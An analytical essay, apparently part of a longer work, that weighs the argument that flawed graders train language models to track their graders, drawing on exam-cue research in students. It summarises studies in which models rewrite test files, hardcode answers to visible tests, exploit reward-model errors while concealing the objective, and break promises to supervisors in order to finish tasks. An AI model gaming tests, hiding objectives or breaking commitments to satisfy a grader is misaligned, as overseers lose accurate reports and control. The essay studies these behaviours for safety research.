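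A score of 16.8% is below chance, so the options still contained clues to the answer. If Sonnet's choice is wrong 83.2% of the time, a person who picks at random among the other three will be right 27.7% of the time. This strategy gains only 2.7 percentage points over chance, compared with 13.6 before the repair, although Ovcharov calls the repaired set "as exploitable" as the original.

Someone who knew how Ovcharov had chosen the new distractors might do better. Distractors chosen for their similarity to the question resembled one another, so the correct answer stood out. Choosing them for their similarity to the correct answer reversed the pattern instead of removing it. Ovcharov found no selection rule that brought blind accuracy to 25%.

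## The argument from students to trained models, premise by premise

Exam designers seldom remove every way to score without knowing the subject, and developers who build graders for AI models face a similar problem. The worry that those models will learn to track their graders rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Flawed graders reward some answers that do not do the task.
2. A learner with many graded attempts picks up strategies that exploit the flaws and carries them to new tasks.
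3. The strategies carry further when the flaws have a cause that the learner can represent.
4. The graders that developers use to train language models share flaws.
5. Training therefore favours a model that tracks the grader.

Evidence from students can support the first three steps, which concern graders and learners in general. The fourth is a factual claim about AI training. The fifth is a conclusion that requires more than the other four steps. A model could also exploit shared flaws through a set of fixed habits, so there must be some reason to think training would produce grader-tracking instead.

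### Flawed graders reward some wrong answers

This step is hardly in doubt for exams. A student who has never read Dickens can get the mark for the "Hard Times" item, and Edgenuity's program gave full marks for lists of keywords.

Graders in AI training can make the same kind of mistake. Developers often train language models on mathematics and code because a program, the verifier, can check the answers. The verifier might run a model's code on ten inputs and accept it if all ten outputs are right, even though the code fails on an eleventh. Moya, Thornley and Lin call such a response an accepted error in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). In one case they cite, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models learned to list each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

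Moya and colleagues work out when training on a flawed verifier makes a model worse at the task. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training pushes *p* up, because *p* is the average reward. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the verifier at first accepts 50% of a model's responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong, so only 40% are correct. The reward has risen by 30 points while the model has become worse at the task. In general, correctness falls whenever

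*p* × (rate at which *q* rises) > (1 − *q*) × (rate at which *p* rises).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. As errors make up more of the accepted responses, they also supply more of the signal that training reinforces, which can lead to still more errors. But learning to answer correctly can reduce errors enough to reverse this trend.

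But a flaw does no harm if the model never produces an answer that exploits it. Some flaws also give no undeserved credit, like the confusing stems in Downing's medical exams, which mostly lowered students' marks. Moya and colleagues exclude such flaws by assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response.

Developers can't tell from the training record alone whether the model has found an exploitable flaw, because the record contains the same questions, responses and rewards whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. Someone has to check a sample of the accepted responses by other means. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

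### Learners carry exploits to new tasks

Students who learned cue rules could use them on unfamiliar questions with the same cues, but gains from test preparation shrank as the tests became less alike. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar carry-over in language models.

The researchers built a task that a model can either solve or cheat on. The model gets several numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The reward depends on the test and on basic formatting, but the researchers separately checked the arithmetic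 against the original problem, so they knew when a model had passed by cheating.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small models directly on this task. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then repeated the training after an extra stage in which models imitated 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only answers that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) passed by cheating. These examples were enough for some models to learn to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, now cheated on up to 96% of problems. A Llama model of similar size hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples.

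To see whether the cheating would spread, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning.

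On the number task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always rewritten the test. On HumanEval, the models cheated in a different way, by writing code that returned the answers to the visible tests without solving the problem. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward and not just one technique.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Another language model classified solutions as cheating or honest, although its labels agreed fairly well with human ones. The percentages also exclude solutions that failed the visible tests, so if training made a model worse at programming, fewer honest solutions would pass and the share that cheated could rise without any more cheating. But this can't easily explain a rise from 4% to 41%. If the number of cheats had stayed the same, the number of honest solutions would have had to fall by 94%, from 24 per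 cheat to about 1.4.

A further experiment also points to the cheating itself. When the researchers penalised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for cheating on the number task, it also cheated less on HumanEval, where its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% with larger penalties.

A sceptic could reply that the two tasks are very similar. Both involve Python code and visible tests, and one rule, "make the visible tests pass", covers both ways of cheating. That rule is broader than "rewrite the test file", but following it doesn't require any idea of who wrote the tests or why. Khalifa and colleagues say they don't know whether such cheating spreads beyond code. Their result is closest to the human finding that a learner can use a familiar kind of cue on unfamiliar questions.

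Six of the eight models never learned to cheat from rewards alone and needed examples, which is also a problem for this step. But developers commonly train models to imitate the outputs of stronger ones and filter those outputs with an imperfect test, as Khalifa and colleagues did. Outputs that cheat can pass the test and become examples, and the same test then rewards cheating during reinforcement learning.

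### A cause the learner can represent

The human evidence for this step is mixed. Sixth-graders who could use one cue were often poor at using another, but job candidates who could tell what an interviewer wanted also did better in simulated work tasks.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested what a language model does when it has learned what graders reward. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on made-up news articles, company memos and research abstracts that described the errors as real. According to these documents, for example, reward models score recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalise advice to see a doctor. This stage of training alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the errors.

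Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with rewards from a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 errors. They held out the other five. The examples gave the model no opportunity to exploit those five, and the simulated reward model gave no credit for doing so.

The model nevertheless began to exploit the held-out errors much more often. One of these errors was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers repeated the test twice with a different five errors held out and got similar results.

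The model also exploited errors it read about only after training. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour blocks of computer code even where they are unnecessary. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes put its answer in a needless code block. It adopted such habits more often when an article attributed the preference to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't simply copying any preference it read about.

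The behaviour seems to have spread from one error to another because the model had learned about the errors. When Marks and colleagues left out the made-up documents but kept the rest of the training, the model exploited held-out and newly announced errors substantially less.

This is good evidence that a model can combine separate tricks into one strategy, but it supports only part of the third step. The errors had no common cause from which the model could have worked out new ones. A preference for chocolate in recipes doesn't help predict a preference for verses about poems, so the model had to read about each error before exploiting it. But a student who knows why question writers hedge the right answer can predict cues that nobody has told her about. Researchers could test a model for this ability by giving the errors a common cause, such as human raters who skim the answers, and leaving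 some of the resulting errors out of the documents.

The researchers also supplied the examiner model, much as ETS explained e-rater to the writing experts who then fooled it. A system that learned only from its rewards might never form an examiner model. But language models learn from large collections of text, which can include research on reward models and their faults. Real models may therefore have learned something about their graders before reinforcement learning begins, though probably not as a list of 52 errors.

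It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has learned one strategy or many habits. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out why a model they had trained behaved oddly. Three teams had access to its training data and discovered the documents about reward models. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, never found the explanation. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, partly because it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model on each one separately. The researchers had made the task harder by training the model to conceal its objective.

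### Do the graders share flaws?

Exam writers in many subjects lengthen the right answer because they all have to defend it. Developers who build graders also face similar tasks and could make similar mistakes.

Balepur and colleagues found that AI benchmarks share many flaws with student exams. They used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against the 19-flaw rubric, and separately looked for leaked questions and shortcuts in the options. Every question they checked in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, broke at least two writing rules. In TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 47% of the questions were already online. The most common writing problems in both benchmarks and student exams were unclear wording and poor distractors.

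Most of these flaws are not the kind that would support the argument. Models scored lower on questions with several writing errors, which suggests that the errors often made the questions confusing instead of giving away the answer. Scores tended to be higher on leaked questions, but remembering an answer is different from exploiting a grader's habits. The counts are also approximate. The best language models' agreement with human judges on writing errors was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

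A more basic objection is that a benchmark usually measures a finished model, while a training grader rewards a model that is still learning, so flaws in benchmarks don't prove that training graders have the same flaws.

The evidence is more direct for one flaw, a test that the model can edit. Khalifa and colleagues gave their task this flaw because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had each documented similar tampering in 2025. A likely cause is that a coding model must be able to change files to do its work, and the tests are often files in the same place. Any developer who trains coding models can have this problem, just as any teacher can write a right answer that is longer than the wrong ones.

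Reward models may also share flaws because they learn to imitate human raters, and a habit common among those raters could appear in many of the models. This may have happened with the essay-scoring programs that BABEL fooled. But the benchmark audit didn't test how far training graders agree in their mistakes, which would require giving many of them the same wrong answers and counting how often they reward the same ones.

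Even if graders share flaws, this may not favour grader-tracking. Suppose every grader gives extra reward for long answers. A model that always writes long answers will collect that reward everywhere without needing to represent a grader. Now suppose half the graders reward long answers and half reward short ones, and the model can tell from each task which kind it faces. A fixed habit works only half the time, while a model that works out what each grader rewards can do well with all of them.

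A simple trick is therefore more widely useful when graders share a flaw, but tracking the grader can be worthwhile when their flaws vary, provided that the model can detect which flaw is present. The argument works best if the flaws look different but have a common cause. For example, a cautious question writer may make correct answers both longer and more hedged. Neither the benchmark audit nor the reports of editable tests show that the flaws in training graders are related in this way.

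### Do trained models follow the grader?

To test whether a history student follows the evidence or her examiner, an observer could give her the same question under a different examiner. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a version of this experiment for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues).

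They began with choices of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained the first on thousands of made-up documents according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

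grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. Otherwise, a model that has learned only that graders reward comprehensions might switch to them because it infers that users like them too. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model treated the grader preference in its prompt as a trap and chose the opposing preference.

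They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. At each checkpoint, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and those three against one another. In every comparison that included the grader, the average gap in its favour across 14 coding tests was larger late in training than early on. The other comparisons changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference it read about. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

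They also tested the model on a choice with more at stake. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
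| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause that dishonesty. The opposite documents had a large effect, making it keep its promise in most cases. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, much more than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

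Training that taught a model to cheat also raised the gap. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing coding tests and that had learned to edit the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average gap on the choice between loops and comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing tests doesn't by itself explain why the model changed its coding style to suit a grader. This is the best evidence here that learning one exploit can accompany broader tracking of graders.

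The rise from 33 to 86 points comes from one style choice on short Python tasks. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood also had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly.

The method may also be biased towards the grader. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The method identified the first two correctly, but on three of four tests, the model trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the model had at least moved towards users compared with the original. A constant bias would matter less for the rise during o3's training, because it would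 affect early and late checkpoints alike.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the documents had failed. Training on them could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The run included no safety training, so it shows what reinforcement learning on abilities can do, but not how strongly a released model follows graders.

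### Habits and aims

Redwood Research distinguishes models that seek reward from models that have learned rote hacks. A model that inserts the expected answer whenever a test is wrong is following a rote hack, and can do so without seeking reward. Redwood suspects that such habits are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and may fail in unfamiliar circumstances. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, can look for another way to earn reward when one stops working.

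High reward doesn't show whether a model has a single motive to seek reward or a collection of separate motives, since Redwood argues that both could earn about the same amount. Redwood also gives several reasons why training might favour the single motive. For example, a single motive is simpler, and training reinforces a pattern of thought on every task where it is useful. The fifth step depends on reasons like these, but Redwood calls the outcome "far from certain". Developers may also find ways to let a model with good motives earn nearly as much reward.

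In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its aim. Suppose a model reads a problem carefully, solves it and earns a reward. Training strengthens the careful reading but doesn't add a desire for reward, because no thought about reward helped to produce the answer. On this view, a model becomes a reward-seeker only if it starts to reason about reward and training reinforces that reasoning.

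Højmark and colleagues accept part of this. They cite Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, and they don't count such a model as reward-seeking.

But recent models do reason about graders. In tests designed to bring this out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of cases. According to the same paper, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. If thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward, the process Turner describes will strengthen that thinking.

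This still doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. It might track the grader to protect some other goal, or out of a learned habit of checking what a grader wants whenever it writes code. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present.

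Redwood describes an experiment that could help distinguish a model that wants only reward on the current task from one that is protecting another goal. Developers would offer a model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it that the control is real, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The first kind of model should accept the offer, while the second might refuse so that it isn't caught. The experiment is difficult because the model may not believe the offer.

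### Where students and models differ

**Students often learn test-taking tricks by having them explained.** Instructors explained the cue rules that students applied to new questions, so the human evidence for the second step doesn't show that marks alone are enough. The failure of the six models to discover cheating by themselves is consistent with this doubt.

But models can also learn from words and examples. They read about graders in their training text, and some of those six began to cheat after seeing about 190 cheating answers among thousands of honest ones. In that respect they resemble coached students, and developers can control part of the coaching. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating answers before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved more problems honestly than with any other remedy they tried.

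**Students take few exams and mostly see total scores.** A student who sees only a total may not learn which guesses were right. A model in reinforcement learning can get a separate score for each of many thousands of answers. On four-option questions, a cue that is right 35% of the time is hard to distinguish from luck after one exam, but after 4,000 questions its success rate is more than 14 standard errors above chance. Models can therefore learn from flaws too weak for any student to notice. This makes the second step more plausible for models than for people.

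The same abundance of feedback weakens the case that a trained model will form a model of its examiner. A student gains from seeing that several weak cues have one cause, but a model trained on thousands of examples of each cue can learn a separate habit for each and may never have to learn the common cause. Plentiful feedback therefore makes exploitation more likely, but doesn't make grader-tracking the most likely form of it.

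**Students keep aims beyond marks.** Fourteen of the 30 Edinburgh law students paid no attention to hints about their final exam. Students may enjoy a subject, dislike treating exams as a game or want to be good lawyers, and they can decide that a few more marks aren't worth the trouble. Reinforcement learning acts directly on whatever produced a model's answer, and the model can't decide to ignore its score. A flawed grader may therefore change a model's behaviour more than the student evidence suggests.

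Grading is only one of the influences on a model. A model begins reinforcement learning with tendencies picked up from human writing, and developers can also train it to be honest. The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, so they show the effect of grading with little to counteract it.

**Using a cue is not the same as wanting marks.** This difference weakens the fifth step more than any of the others. Tests of test-wiseness measure whether students can exploit a cue, not what they care about. A pupil who picks the longest option when she is stuck may love the subject and have no other way to choose. Even if she applied every cue rule perfectly in every exam, that wouldn't show that marks had become her aim.

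The experiment with the broken promise bears more directly on the question of aims, because the model had to choose between the grader and someone else. Ordinary exams seldom force such a choice on students, though a physics undergraduate faces a mild version of it when she writes in a school chemistry exam that mass is conserved. She would use the more exact law in a laboratory where the difference mattered, but no one could tell that from her chemistry mark.
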